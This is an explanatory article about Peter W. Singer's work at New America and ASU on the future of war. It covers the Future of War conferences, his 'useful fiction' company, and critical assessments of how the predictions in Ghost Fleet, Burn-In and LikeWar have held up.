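# Peter W. Singer's work at New America on AI, robotics and future war

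## Who is Peter W. Singer, and what is the Future of War project?

Peter Warren Singer (born 1974) is an American political scientist who writes about how robots, hacking, social media and, lately, AI affect war. He is a strategist and senior fellow at New America, a think tank in Washington, D.C., and a professor of practice at Arizona State University (ASU). He is also a founder of Useful Fiction LLC, which armed forces and businesses pay to write stories about the future. He is not Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher who wrote *Animal Liberation*.

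### From Brookings to New America

Singer earned a doctorate in government at Harvard and made his name with books about people who fight without being regular soldiers. *Corporate Warriors* (2003) is about companies that sell military services, and *Children at War* (2005) is about child soldiers. He spent much of his early career at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and became the founding director of its Center for 21st Century Security and Intelligence. Singer (2026) writes in *Full Site Text*, a plain-text copy of his website, that he was the youngest person Brookings had named a senior fellow. He also coordinated the defense policy task force for Barack Obama's 2008 campaign.

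*Wired for War* (2009) is the book from Singer's time at Brookings that matters most for his later work. The American force that invaded Iraq in 2003 had no robots on the ground, and Singer projected as many as 12,000 by the end of 2008. He argued that earlier weapons had changed the speed, reach or destructiveness of war, whereas robots change who does the fighting and so end the human monopoly on it. A drone pilot can fight over Iraq from a base in Nevada and drive home for dinner. A government that risks machines instead of soldiers has less to explain to voters, so it may use force more readily. The machines are also cheap enough for insurgents to buy or build. Because human controllers are slow, commanders have a constant incentive to hand more decisions to software, though it is legally unsettled who is responsible when the software gets one wrong. Singer inferred the point about voters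 from the politics of casualties and had not measured it. But most of the argument concerns incentives and very little of it depends on any particular robot, so he could later apply it to AI with few changes.

By autumn 2014 Singer had moved to New America, which the writer Michael Lind and others had founded in 1999. Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former head of policy planning at the State Department, was then running it. Its fellows include journalists, former officials and academics, and they write mostly for policymakers and the general public.

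### The Future of War project

The Future of War project was a partnership between New America and ASU. The university's student newspaper reported it in September 2014 in The State Press' *ASU partners with New America to create Future of War Project*, and the organizers said work had begun that summer. Slaughter justified the project in ASU News' *ASU partners with New America on Future of War* by arguing that American law and politics still drew sharp lines between war and crime, between states and other armed groups, and between domestic and foreign affairs, and that those lines had become increasingly arbitrary. Nearly a decade and a half of fighting after September 11 had involved drones, mass surveillance and stateless enemies, which did not fit most of these distinctions.

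The project's organizers wanted to describe how warfare would evolve over the next decade and beyond, predict how this would affect the state, and develop "new paradigms" for dealing with armed conflict. From the start, their topics included autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. They also included surveillance, cyberwar, the militarization of space, climate change and competition over resources. Staff and fellows at New America managed the work, with guidance at ASU from a new Center on the Future of War. The partnership gave New America access to ASU's researchers and gave ASU an audience in Washington that, as one of the project's directors told The State Press, "scholars and academics often don't reach."

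Peter Bergen and Daniel Rothenberg led the project. Bergen is a journalist who produced Osama bin Laden's first television interview, in 1997, and Rothenberg is an ASU professor who works on human rights and the aftermath of war. Singer was one of the experts on the 24-person team listed in the launch announcement. The project's output as a whole is therefore not a guide to his views, and most of it was about other subjects.

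### What happened at the conferences

The project's main public product was an annual conference in Washington, first held on February 24 and 25, 2015. The program, New America and Arizona State University's *Future of War First Annual Conference* (2015), lists 23 sessions after the welcome, ranging from ten minutes to an hour. In many of them, a journalist interviewed a senior official. Wolf Blitzer of CNN interviewed General Raymond Odierno, the Army's chief of staff, and Barbara Starr, also of CNN, interviewed Arati Prabhakar, who ran the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Senator John McCain had the last slot. Academics filled many of the panels, and the psychologist Steven Pinker discussed why violent conflict had declined over the long term.

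Singer sat on the opening panel, which discussed whether armed forces would come to rely on autonomous weapons. The other panelists were Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directed a laboratory on humans and automation; Werner Dahm, a former chief scientist of the Air Force; and Ann Rondeau, a retired vice admiral. The next day Singer joined a panel on how the century's wars would be fought, then introduced a talk on cyberwar by Zane Markel, a Naval Academy student who was researching how machine learning could detect malicious software. The two days also covered subjects far from robotics. According to ASU News' *ASU-led conference underscores the changing nature of war*, ASU's president warned of biological weapons that could alter a whole gene pool, and a Homeland Security official said the only sure protection from a determined hacker was to throw away the computer.

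In 2016 the organizers cut the event to one day, March 10. Singer's part was a 45-minute interview with General Robert Neller, the commandant of the Marine Corps, titled "How Will Marines Fight in the Future?" Judging by the program, New America and Arizona State University's *Future of War 2016* (2016), none of the 15 sessions had AI or robots as its stated subject. The nearest was probably the closing panel on military innovation, whose speakers included Lynne Parker, head of the National Science Foundation's division for information and intelligent systems. The program also lists *Ghost Fleet*, Singer's 2015 novel with August Cole, among the year's work on the project's topics, along with nonfiction books on terrorism and a report on Westerners who had joined the Islamic State.

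The Future of War conference on April 9, 2018, included a panel on whether the Pentagon was ready for AI. The speakers were Michael Griffin, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering; the chief technology officer of the arms maker Northrop Grumman; and Evanna Hu, a technologist who had co-founded a company called Omelas. Singer was not on that panel. New America and Arizona State University's *Future of War Conference 2018* (2018) lists him on a panel about winning "the Cyber War of 2028" and then as the interviewer of General Stephen Wilson, the Air Force's second-ranking officer.

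In total, two of the 50 sessions across the three programs had AI or robots in the title. Counting titles understates how often these subjects came up, since a general who talks about the future of the Air Force will very likely talk about drones. Still, the conferences were about war in general, with a heavy focus on the Middle East and military leadership, and did not amount to a research program on AI. They let an audience watch someone with Singer's interests question the head of a military service. It is hard to establish from outside whether the answers changed anything.

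### What became of the project

The name "Future of War" gradually fell out of use. The organizers renamed the conference the Future Security Forum in 2019 to signal a broader idea of security, and held it online from 2020 to 2022, according to the Future Security Initiative's *Future Security Forum*. In 2023 ASU and New America launched the Future Security Initiative, again with Bergen and Rothenberg as co-directors. It is much larger than the old project. The Future Security Initiative's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists a team of 60 and more than $26 million in externally funded research, much of it on irregular warfare, proxy forces, and human rights in Iraq and Syria.

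Singer ran two of its projects in 2025. *The China Intelligence*, a column on Chinese military technology for the news site Defense One, published 23 articles that year. #ShareTheMicInCyber is a fellowship for people from groups with little presence in cybersecurity. One of its fellows gave the only talk whose title was about AI at the forum of October 22, 2025, speaking for ten minutes on securing AI systems. The schedule from Future Security Initiative (2025) lists Singer directly after her, interviewing Northrop Grumman's chief technology officer about defense technology, and again in the afternoon, giving a talk on lessons for the future of war.

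The twelfth forum, held on September 15, 2026, was retrospective. New America's *12th Annual Future Security Forum* (2026) is subtitled "25 Years After September 11," and Security & Defence PLuS's *Future Security Forum* (2026) lists the topics as counterterrorism, war reporting, the views of America's allies and the Iran War. So the 2014 partnership continues under another name with the same directors, but Singer's writing on AI now appears mostly elsewhere.

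### Useful fiction, the method and the company

Much of his effort has gone into stories based on documented research and written to inform decisions. He and Cole, who used to cover the defense industry for the *Wall Street Journal*, call this useful fiction. They also call it fictional intelligence, or FICINT, modeled on intelligence agencies' abbreviations such as HUMINT, which is intelligence from human sources. Useful fiction is more constrained than an ordinary thriller. The writers start from research or a client's problem, keep to technology that exists or plausibly soon could, and build characters and a plot around it.

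Singer's case for the method is mostly about attention. At an Army conference in October 2024, he described a "double challenge" for organizations that look ahead, which must understand a new technology and then persuade their own members to change because of it. A report competes with everything else in an officer's inbox, while a story also engages the emotions and can cast an organization's members as heroes of the change rather than its victims. Defense One (2026) announced a monthly fiction column by the two men, replacing Singer's China column, and quoted him as calling the stories "not predictions, but tools for better thinking." On those terms, a scenario has not failed just because it never happens.

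The main hazard of useful fiction is that the vividness that makes a story memorable can also make it seem more likely than it is. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations. Forecasters who read a version in which the Soviets first invaded Poland gave a higher probability than those who read about the suspension alone. This is an error, because adding an event to a scenario can never make it more likely. A novel adds many events, so it can lead a staff officer to overrate the future it depicts, even as it widens the range of futures the officer considers.

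Singer and Cole founded Useful Fiction LLC in 2021, having already written for the CIA, the Norwegian Army, a NATO innovation office and the video game publisher Ubisoft. The company says it has worked for more than 50 organizations since its founding. It sells short stories, graphic novellas, storylines for war games, talks, and training for clients who want to write their own stories. One of its events for the US military was called "AI: What Leaders Need to Know." The company treats both names of the method as trademarks. Its descriptions of its own work need some care, because its *Full Content for LLMs* credits the anthology *Stories from Tomorrow* to the US Army, whereas Singer lists stories under that title as work for DSTL, the British defense ministry's research laboratory.

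Its most ambitious Army commission is *Task Force Talon*, a novel meant to teach Field Manual 3-0, the Army's guide to large operations. Army Times' *Army taps Ghost Fleet authors to write novel on multi-domain warfare* (2024) describes a plot in which Major Derek Washington joins a new unit in an unnamed allied country shortly before a major war reaches it. He has to lead under drone surveillance, cyberattacks and AI-generated video aimed at soldiers' families. The Army gave no release date, and Singer promised more information "in coming months." Two years later, the book does not seem to be out. It was not among the books listed on Singer's website in June 2026, and no release announcement has turned up since.

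The press of the Joint Special Operations University published *Operation LOCK-IN* (Cole and Singer, 2026) on June 3, 2026. It follows near-future special operations teams on an irregular warfare mission, using technology that Cole and Singer expect such teams to have soon. They wrote it in support of US Special Operations Command and its annual convention. The press added a note that it had published their text unaltered and that the views were theirs, not the government's.

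### His interests, and the claims made for his influence

Singer tells military officers that stories move institutions better than briefings do, and his company sells them such stories, which it calls useful fiction. He has also consulted for the US military, the intelligence agencies and the FBI, and served on a NATO advisory board on unmanned ships and one for the National Security Agency. He has advised companies including Skydio, a drone maker that sells to the US Army, and Zignal, which sells software for monitoring social media. He has written at length about drones, and his 2018 book with Emerson Brooking, *LikeWar*, is about conflict on social media. He lists all of these ties on his website, and people who study military technology often do work for the firms that make it. The ties are still a reason to look for outside evidence when he argues that armed forces should adopt something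 faster.

The organizations that sponsor, publish and praise Singer's work also overlap. Defense One has sponsored the conferences and published both of his columns. The university that published *Operation LOCK-IN* has also sponsored the forum. In one of the testimonials on Useful Fiction LLC's *Proven Impact*, a commander of Special Operations Command, which is a client, called the method a "game-changing capability." Such praise is evidence that customers were pleased, but not that they made better decisions.

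Most statements about Singer's influence come from him or from organizations he belongs to. He writes that no author, "living or dead," has more books on the US military's professional reading lists, and the Defense One press release repeated the line. The claim could be checked against the lists, but neither source gives a count. *Peter Warren Singer*, New America's staff biography, says *Ghost Fleet* led to briefings "everywhere from the White House to the Pentagon." Useful Fiction LLC goes further and says the novel influenced real procurement and doctrine decisions, but names none in that passage. The Future Security Initiative says material from the China column went into briefings for the White House and for senior leaders of the Army, Air Force and Navy. The closest to outside confirmation is the Army Times report that *Ghost Fleet* had won over numerous generals and admirals and prompted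 workshops in the Marine Corps. Its reporter disclosed at the end that she had worked as a consultant for Useful Fiction LLC.

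## What do Ghost Fleet and Burn-In predict, and how have they held up?

*Ghost Fleet* (2015) is a thriller about a war in the 2020s in which China and Russia knock out American forces in the Pacific and China occupies Hawaii. *Burn-In* (2020) pairs an FBI agent with a robot in a future Washington where many people have lost their jobs to software. Singer and August Cole backed both novels with endnotes, and both books later went onto US military reading lists, according to Defense One. Neither novel attaches probabilities to its events, so it is easier to say which events came true than how good the two men are at forecasting.

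### How the United States loses Hawaii and gets it back

In *Ghost Fleet*, a council of military officers and business magnates called the Directorate has replaced the Communist Party as the ruler of China, and Chinese explorers have found a vast oil deposit in the deep sea near Guam, an American territory. Peter Garretson, an Air Force officer, recounts in a review for *Strategic Studies Quarterly* that China forms a temporary alliance with Russia and plans a limited war. It wants to push the Americans far back across the Pacific and then negotiate for the deposit.

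The attack in *Ghost Fleet* begins in space, where a Chinese laser disables American satellites. Aircraft then strike the US bases in Japan. In Honolulu, seemingly harmless container ships release missiles, mines and small drones against the fleet and the airfields, then unload tanks. One Marine takes off in his F-35 fighter, but a hidden hardware flaw makes the jet an easy target. China holds Hawaii mainly as something to trade.

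After this the Americans no longer trust their networked weapons, so they go back to older ones. "Ghost fleet" is a nickname for the mothballed ships the Navy keeps in places like Suisun Bay, near San Francisco. In the interviews on the Ghost Fleet website, Singer said the novel grew out of asking what could force the Navy to bring them back. In the story, the Navy refits old hulls with lasers and a railgun, which fires projectiles with electromagnets instead of chemical propellant. New allies provide diesel submarines, and a flamboyant technology billionaire sends mercenaries and hackers to retake space. Marines who escaped into the jungle wage an insurgency against the occupiers, partly with methods that American troops had faced in Iraq and Afghanistan. At the climax, the destroyer USS *Zumwalt* fires its railgun at Chinese positions ashore.

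### What the endnotes support

Gizmodo's *How Ghost Fleet Nails The Perfect Vision of World War III* counted 374 citations in the novel's 23 pages of endnotes. Singer and Cole required every technology in the book to be already in use, in prototype or in research and development. Their sources included DARPA contracts, trade shows and Chinese laboratory research.

A note of this kind can show that a technology existed in 2015, but not that it would work as it does in the scene. For the sabotaged F-35, Singer said the novel cites a DARPA presentation in which 78 percent of the jet's microchips came from a potential enemy. That figure makes sabotage conceivable, but the scene also requires someone to have planted a flaw that no inspector found and that worked on command. The novel goes further beyond its source when a Chinese scientist interrogates a Russian general through wires in his brain.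 The research behind that scene let a paralyzed man move a cursor by thinking, whereas the fictional scientist tries to change his prisoner's memories and will.

Eric Murphy, a mathematician and strategist for the Air Force, objected to this in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Ghost Fleet* (2015). He argued that the notes raise readers' confidence in the story without making it more probable. He also compared the plot to predicting a run of heads in coin tosses, because each American blunder or Chinese success might be likely on its own while the whole chain is not. Suppose the attack needs eight independent things to go right, each with an 80 percent chance. The chance that all eight go right is 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 17 percent. The true figure could be higher because real steps are not independent. A China that had sabotaged American chips, for example, would also be more likely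 to attack the satellites.

### The railgun from 2015 to 2026

The railgun, one of the programs Singer and Cole researched, decides the novel's last battle. Halfway through the book, an admiral inspecting the *Zumwalt* predicts that a working railgun would be "a game-changer for the fleet; maybe for the entire war." The gun needs enormous amounts of electricity, and a brilliant scientist solves that problem in time.

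The Navy fired a prototype railgun at a test site in Virginia in 2016 but never fired it at sea. TWZ's *Railgun Being Fired By U.S. Navy Again After Abandoning It For Years* describes problems with railguns, including their demand for power and cooling and rapid barrel wear. In 2021 the Navy announced that it would end the work and store the hardware.

The Navy fired the railgun again over three days in February 2025, in New Mexico, for an office that works on hypersonic technology. Those tests may have had nothing to do with developing the gun itself. In December 2025 President Trump announced a new class of battleships, and the plans include a railgun (Olay, *Trump Announces New Class of Battleship*). Construction of the first ship is not due to begin until the early 2030s. General Atomics, a likely supplier, said it still needed to hear what the Navy wanted the gun to do (Naval News, *GA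 Examining Role of Railguns on Trump-class Battleships*). Japan is further along, and fired a railgun from a ship at a target vessel in 2025.

Singer and Cole picked a weapon that several navies still want, the railgun, but they were too optimistic about how soon the American one would work. Ghost Fleet is set in the 2020s, and the US Navy is very unlikely to have a railgun in service before the decade ends.

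### The authors' own review

Singer and Cole (2025) reviewed their predictions in *Ghost Fleet, Ten Years Later*, an interview with the defense site War on the Rocks for the novel's tenth anniversary. They said cyber weapons, fragile supply chains and increasingly autonomous drones had gone from neglected to mainstream subjects. They also listed what they call "Ghost Fleet moments": deepening military ties between China and Russia, the Navy retiring its railgun program too early, and an eccentric, space-obsessed billionaire inserting himself into national security. They did not name the billionaire, but most readers will think of Elon Musk.

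The interviewer also asked what had not developed as they anticipated. Singer and Cole named an omission rather than a failed prediction. They had lacked room to say much about how information warfare and political division inside America would affect a war. The novel has a little of both. A security guard films the start of the war on his phone, so his followers know about it while hacking has left Washington unaware, and a movement of isolationist politicians is willing to accept defeat. They would now include much more.

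As of December 2026, the Communist Party still governs China, and China and the United States have not gone to war. The war in *Ghost Fleet* could in principle still happen, since the decade has three years left.

A list of correct predictions that the authors chose afterwards cannot measure their skill, because a book with this many ideas will get some right whatever its quality. If a novel had 200 checkable ideas and each had a one in ten chance of coming true, about 20 would. Some of the correct predictions were also easy. Singer himself pointed out in 2015 that Russia and China had signed more than 30 agreements in a few months and held joint exercises, so closer ties only required that trend to continue.

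A proper test needs a list of claims fixed in advance, each with a deadline and a probability. Singer and Cole gave no probabilities, so their predictions can't be graded with a standard measure such as the Brier score. That score is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gave closer ties between China and Russia a 90 percent chance would get 0.01 on that claim, because the ties did grow closer. A 30 percent chance of war by 2030 would get 0.09 if no war came. Answering "50 percent" to everything scores 0.25.

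Singer and Cole usually reply that their stories are not predictions. That is a reasonable defense of what they got wrong, but it also means they can't take credit for what they got right. They can still fairly claim to have chosen a good subject. When they began Ghost Fleet in 2012, Washington was preoccupied with terrorism and insurgency, and official American strategy still welcomed a prosperous China in 2015. They were early but not alone, since President Obama had announced a shift of attention to Asia in 2011.

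### The critics of Ghost Fleet, and the replies

In *The Uses and Limits of Speculative Fiction*, Mark Jacobsen, an Air Force colonel who helps run a program at the service's Air University, compares three novels about a war between America and China. He credits *Ghost Fleet* with popularizing the idea that such a war was possible and needed preparation, but calls it "fundamentally a book about gadgets on the battlefield." He thinks it repeats an American habit of expecting superior technology and tactical victories to add up to winning a war. When an unnamed military professor similarly called Singer and Cole techno-optimists, they replied that he had missed the point, which was that misplaced faith in technology leads to disaster. The novel partly supports both readings, because the networked weapons fail at the start and a better weapon wins at the end.

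The near absence of nuclear weapons in *Ghost Fleet* is harder to defend. Jacobsen thinks the risk of escalation would overshadow any real war between the two countries, and Murphy complained that the novel dismisses it. Singer joked in 2015 that a nuclear version would make a much shorter book, but added that both militaries do plan for conventional war and that leaders might choose not to use nuclear weapons. That is true, but the plot depends on the war staying conventional, so readers will not learn much from it about whether a real war over Hawaii could.

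Others have suspected that the novel helps to justify a military build-up. A Chinese officer wrote in a review for a military college that Singer and Cole wanted to justify a build-up to start a war with China. They replied that the war in their book neither starts nor ends well for the United States. When *The American Conservative* asked in 2015 whether the book would help the Navy and the defense industry get bigger budgets, Singer said they did not need his help and that he worried more about money going to the wrong equipment. The first reply addresses the charge of wanting a war, but Singer and Cole have since weakened their case on budgets by boasting in the 2025 interview that their method had helped win approval for "literally billion-dollar investments."

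Hardly anyone praises the characters. Murphy found them shallower than stick figures. Brent Ziarnick, who reviewed the novel for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, called them wooden and guessed that readers would remember the technology but none of the names. He still endorsed the book, with reservations, as a way to teach people about modern warfare. Singer and Cole seem to disagree about the characters, which are what they would insist on keeping in a film.

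### A robot on trial in Burn-In

A burn-in runs a device continuously to expose its defects before anyone relies on it. In *Burn-In*, the device is TAMS, the Tactical Autonomous Mobility System, a five-foot robot with humanlike features. Lara Keegan, a former Marine turned FBI agent, has to find out what it can do on the job. Her superiors disagree about whether they want her to succeed. Ankersen, in *'In a Narrow Alley'*, describes her attitude toward the robot changing from hostility to resignation to appreciation.

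TAMS begins as little more than a drone and learns from Keegan. It can recognize a face in the street and pull up everything from the person's criminal record to their favorite playlist, but it lacks Keegan's intuition, and she finds that she is useful where the data are insufficient. The villain, Preston, has suffered a terrible loss that machines caused, and he wants to destroy the network that runs both the machines and daily life. Keegan can stop him only with the help of machines, including TAMS.

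Her husband, Jared, was a well-paid lawyer until an algorithm replaced him. He now picks up short jobs in virtual reality, such as keeping elderly people company, and spends his days on the couch in pajamas, hating machines. Discontent is widespread. Bebber's review of *Burn-In* describes a veterans' group occupying parts of Washington, much as unemployed veterans of the First World War did in 1932. After a series of disasters, Americans of every political leaning protest against "out-of-control technology" with no clear idea of what to do about it.

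### Jobs and robots in 2026

American University's *Book Review* places *Burn-In* about 20 years in the future, around 2040. It is too early to say whether the novel's predictions are right or wrong, so we can only ask whether events are heading that way.

Mass unemployment has not arrived. The US unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, December 2026). However, young people may already be in trouble. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, November 2026) covered a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic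 trend would predict. The report attributed the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and named AI as a possible cause.

It is hard to tell how much of this AI has caused. In Canada, youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI (*StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, Head Topics, November 2026). As for people like Jared, who lose a job they already have, Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (*Goldman crunches the layoff math*, Fortune, December 2026). That is a small number in an economy with roughly 160 million jobs, and companies may have reasons to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. So far, the person in difficulty is more likely to be a graduate looking for a first job than an established lawyer.

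The politics are also milder than in the novel, where the capital is occupied. The law firm WilmerHale noted in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026) that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses in the 2026 midterm elections.

Robots are improving quickly, mostly in places more orderly than a city street. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) reported that a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026), the best general-purpose language model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. TAMS has to chase suspects through a city and judge what strangers are about to do, which is much harder than packing parts. The novel's self-driving cars are the closest to being real. Waymo's driverless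 cars give more than half a million rides a week, although California barred them from freeways in November 2026 after several drove into a construction closure (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, November 2026).

### Who has used the novels, and how

Jacobsen writes that numerous commanders asked their subordinates to read *Ghost Fleet*. Its authors have claimed much more influence, according to New Lines Magazine's *The Imagined Intelligence Seducing the Military*, saying that the novel prompted three government investigations into military vulnerabilities, changes in training, and a $3.6 billion program of unmanned ships named after it. The program's name is weak evidence of the novel's influence, because "ghost fleet" was already Navy slang, and the program might have existed without the novel even if it did take its name from it.

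The clearest misuse happened in Indonesia. In a March 2018 speech, Prabowo Subianto, a former general who led the Gerindra party and became president in 2024, said that studies in other countries had declared Indonesia "no more in 2030." Indoleft's *Author of sci-fi novel quoted by Prabowo in fiery campaign speech* (2018) identified the source as *Ghost Fleet*. Journalists made the connection because Prabowo had praised the book and mentioned its 2030 date in earlier talks, as Coconuts' *'Ghost Fleet' fiasco* explained. He blamed the danger on domestic conditions, telling his audience that 1 percent of the people controlled 80 percent of the land, according to Tempo's *Prabowo Quotes Fiction Book Content in His Speech*.

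Prabowo's defense largely confirms the reports. Tempo's *Prabowo Clarifies Statement of Indonesia No Longer Exist in 2030* reports that he told journalists strategic intelligence experts sometimes write scenarios as novels. Cole tweeted, "Fiction, not prediction right?" and Singer answered, "Ask the Indonesian general." Kompas' *Indonesia Will Go On* (2018) said the speech had caused public anxiety and "a politics of fear." Singer and Cole are not responsible for what a politician does with their book, but Prabowo trusted it because experts had written it, and they rely heavily on their expertise to sell their fiction.

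American politicians did the same with Tom Clancy, whose *Red Storm Rising* was one of the models for *Ghost Fleet*. Senator Dan Quayle cited the novel as proof that anti-satellite weapons were useful, and a congressman cited it to support a shipping bill, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Tom Clancy Novels Shaped American Foreign Policy* (2018).

### Does fiction change what people think about weapons?

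The authors' company, Useful Fiction LLC, says research has found that stories influence policymakers' actions more than even the most "canonical academic sources." Anecdotes like Quayle's fit that claim, but they cannot show whether a story changed a politician's mind or gave him an example of something he already believed.

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter ran an experiment, which they summarized for Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots, and what they thought of autonomous weapons. Half answered the film questions first, so that science fiction would be on their minds. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made people more hostile to them.

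Neither the order of the questions nor the label made a significant difference across the whole sample. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first. But their viewing habits were not assigned, and people who already worry about machines may watch more films about them.

The experiment also differs from what Singer and Cole do. A reminder of *The Terminator* is much weaker than a 400-page novel, and the respondents were ordinary citizens, whereas Singer and Cole write largely for officers and officials. The result for heavy viewers is consistent with an effect on enthusiasts, and officers who choose to read military thrillers may well be enthusiasts. Plain information can also affect opinion. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that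 people in an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China responded similarly to information about targeting risks, and that it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

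## What does LikeWar claim about conflict on social media, and is it right?

Singer and Cole left most of information warfare out of *Ghost Fleet*, but Singer devoted a separate book to it, *LikeWar* (2018), written with Emerson Brooking, a former research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations. Singer and Brooking argue that social media has become a place where people fight wars as well as watch them. In *Gaza and the Future of Information Warfare* (2023), they define LikeWar as "a political and military competition for command of attention." While hackers in a cyberwar break into computers, each side in a LikeWar targets the people using them, trying to get them to like and share its version of events.

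### The argument of the book

Attention is limited, and the internet lets anyone compete for it. An event has little political force unless people hear of it and believe it, so an invented atrocity can matter more than a real one. The companies that run the platforms decide what spreads and what disappears, which has given their engineers power in conflicts they may know little about. Facebook, for instance, once banned praise for violent resistance to the occupation of an internationally recognized state, and the rule led to mass deletions of posts from Palestine, Kashmir and Western Sahara. Singer and Brooking conclude that there is "no neutral ground," since even ordinary users help decide what others see each time they like or share a post.

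LikeWar names five features that help a message win: narrative, emotion, authenticity, community and inundation. A good narrative is simple, fits a story the audience already knows, and adds something new. Anger is the emotion that spreads best, according to a Chinese study of 70 million messages on the platform Weibo. Authenticity means seeming like a real person, which Taylor Swift achieved by commenting on her fans' posts and Islamic State fighters achieved by posting pictures of their cats. Community gives lonely people somewhere to belong. Inundation means putting out a lot of material and repeating whatever works. Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, for example, ran almost six million versions of its online ads.

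### The fall of Mosul

The book's main military example is the Islamic State's capture of Mosul, an Iraqi city of 1.8 million people, in June 2014. The group announced its offensive with the hashtag #AllEyesOnISIS, and the online campaign had all five features. Its narrative was of an unstoppable army, and execution videos spread terror. Fighters' selfies made the campaign look authentic. Supporters abroad linked their accounts to it through a phone app, and automated accounts helped push the hashtag to the top of Arabic Twitter.

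Mosul's garrison had 25,000 men on paper and about 10,000 in reality. Singer and Brooking write that these men followed the advance on their phones and began to ask each other whether to fight or flee. Thousands left, along with most of the police and nearly half a million civilians, and about 1,500 attackers took the city. Singer and Brooking call this "a victory that shouldn't have been possible" and compare the hashtag to the radio broadcasts that spread panic in France in 1940.

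But Mosul might have fallen without Twitter. LikeWar itself reports that the army in the region was undertrained and often unpaid, that corrupt officers had invented many of the missing soldiers, and that the Islamic State had already recruited spies and insurgents among a Sunni population that distrusted the government. The book's endnote on the soldiers' departure also cites an article whose headline says the army did not desert Mosul but was ordered to leave, and the main text never mentions such orders. Frightened commanders may have given them, so the propaganda could still have had an effect. To show that it did, Singer and Brooking would need something like evidence that units which saw more of the campaign collapsed sooner, and they offer none. Most likely, the hashtag sped up the collapse of an army that was already close to it.

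The Iraqi army returned to Mosul in 2016 with mobile phone towers on trucks and its own hashtag, #FreeMosul. This time the defenders stayed, and the army fought for about nine months to drive them out.

The Islamic State's recruiting is better evidence for the book's argument. More than 30,000 foreigners from nearly a hundred countries joined the group, and some recruits who were stopped in time described online friendships that had developed over weeks or months. But the group was partly advertising its victories on the ground.

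### What the book expected of AI

Most chatbots in 2018 recited lines from a script. Singer and Brooking expected neural networks, which learn patterns from large numbers of examples, to produce chatbots that could pass for people, which they called MADCOMs (machine-driven communications tools). Given enough data about voters, a MADCOM could "spin a personalized narrative for every resident in a country." They also expected software to copy a voice almost perfectly from a few hours of recordings and to make convincing video of events that never happened. They predicted that platforms would use neural networks to catch the fakes, and that the outcome would depend on which side's networks improved faster.

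As a technical forecast, this has held up much better than the railgun in *Ghost Fleet*. Chatbots now converse fluently, and people post AI-made pictures as evidence from real wars. In the first month of the war in Gaza, according to Singer and Brooking, AI-generated images of child casualties circulated as real. Cruder material circulated too, including an old photograph of a Thai child in a Halloween costume that users passed off as proof that Palestinians were staging deaths. Other users claimed that photographs of children who really had died were fake. Good forgeries make it easier to deny that real photographs are genuine.

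### Proposals for governments, companies and schools

Singer and Brooking want governments to treat online manipulation as they treat cyberattacks. Their models are Finland, Sweden and the Baltic states, which combine public education with election safeguards and open tracking of foreign disinformation. They also want the United States to create a group like the Cold War's Active Measures Working Group, which brought together spies, diplomats and broadcasters to expose false stories planted by the KGB.

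LikeWar argues that social media companies should stop claiming to be neutral, work out how people might abuse a feature before releasing it, and show users the specific falsehoods that fooled them. Of the large platforms, only Reddit had kept its known Russian accounts available for the public to examine. The requests for disclosure are easier to defend than the book's call for companies to act as "arbiters of the truth." The book reports that Facebook deleted posts in which Rohingya Muslims documented the Myanmar army's crimes against them, which is good reason to doubt that companies would judge well.

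LikeWar recommends that schools expose children to false headlines and let them play with software that alters images. It also recommends what it calls lateral thinking, which means leaving a page to see what other sites say about it. Stanford researchers found that professional fact-checkers did this and judged websites faster and more accurately than undergraduates or historians with doctorates, who tended to stay on the page. The comparison shows that the habit is useful, but not that a school course can teach it.

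Singer returned to this cause in 2021 under the name "cyber citizenship." He argued in *Time* that teaching it should become a national priority, and that July New America published a longer piece presenting it as a bridge between education and national security. He also argued for inoculating troops against false information. Teaching people to check claims is probably the least risky of his proposals, because nobody has to decide for them what is true.

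### Ukraine and Gaza

Singer applied the idea most boldly in *How Ukraine Won The #LikeWar*, published by *Politico* in March 2022, about two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. He wrote that Ukraine had "already won" the online contest for hearts and minds and that it was too late for Russia to change the story. He identified ten themes in Ukraine's messaging. The first was "pre-bunking," or exposing an expected lie before the other side can tell it. Western governments and amateur investigators had published evidence of the Russian build-up, which spoiled Moscow's plan to present the invasion as an emergency rescue. Other themes included heroes, martyrs, mockery, President Zelensky's selfies from the streets of Kyiv, and soldiers with kittens.

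As proof, Singer pointed out that support for Zelensky had risen from 23 to 91 percent, that Western countries had promised weapons and imposed sanctions, and that the Ukrainian state had not collapsed. But all of this followed an invasion as well as a messaging campaign, and an invasion usually rallies people behind their leader even without such a campaign. DFRLab's *How Ukraine fights Russian disinformation* (2024) lists as one lesson that actions speak louder than words, because once Russian atrocities were horrifying enough, no story about a brotherly Russia could convince people. The case for a separate effect is strongest for pre-bunking, since it came before the invasion and deprived Russia of a pretext.

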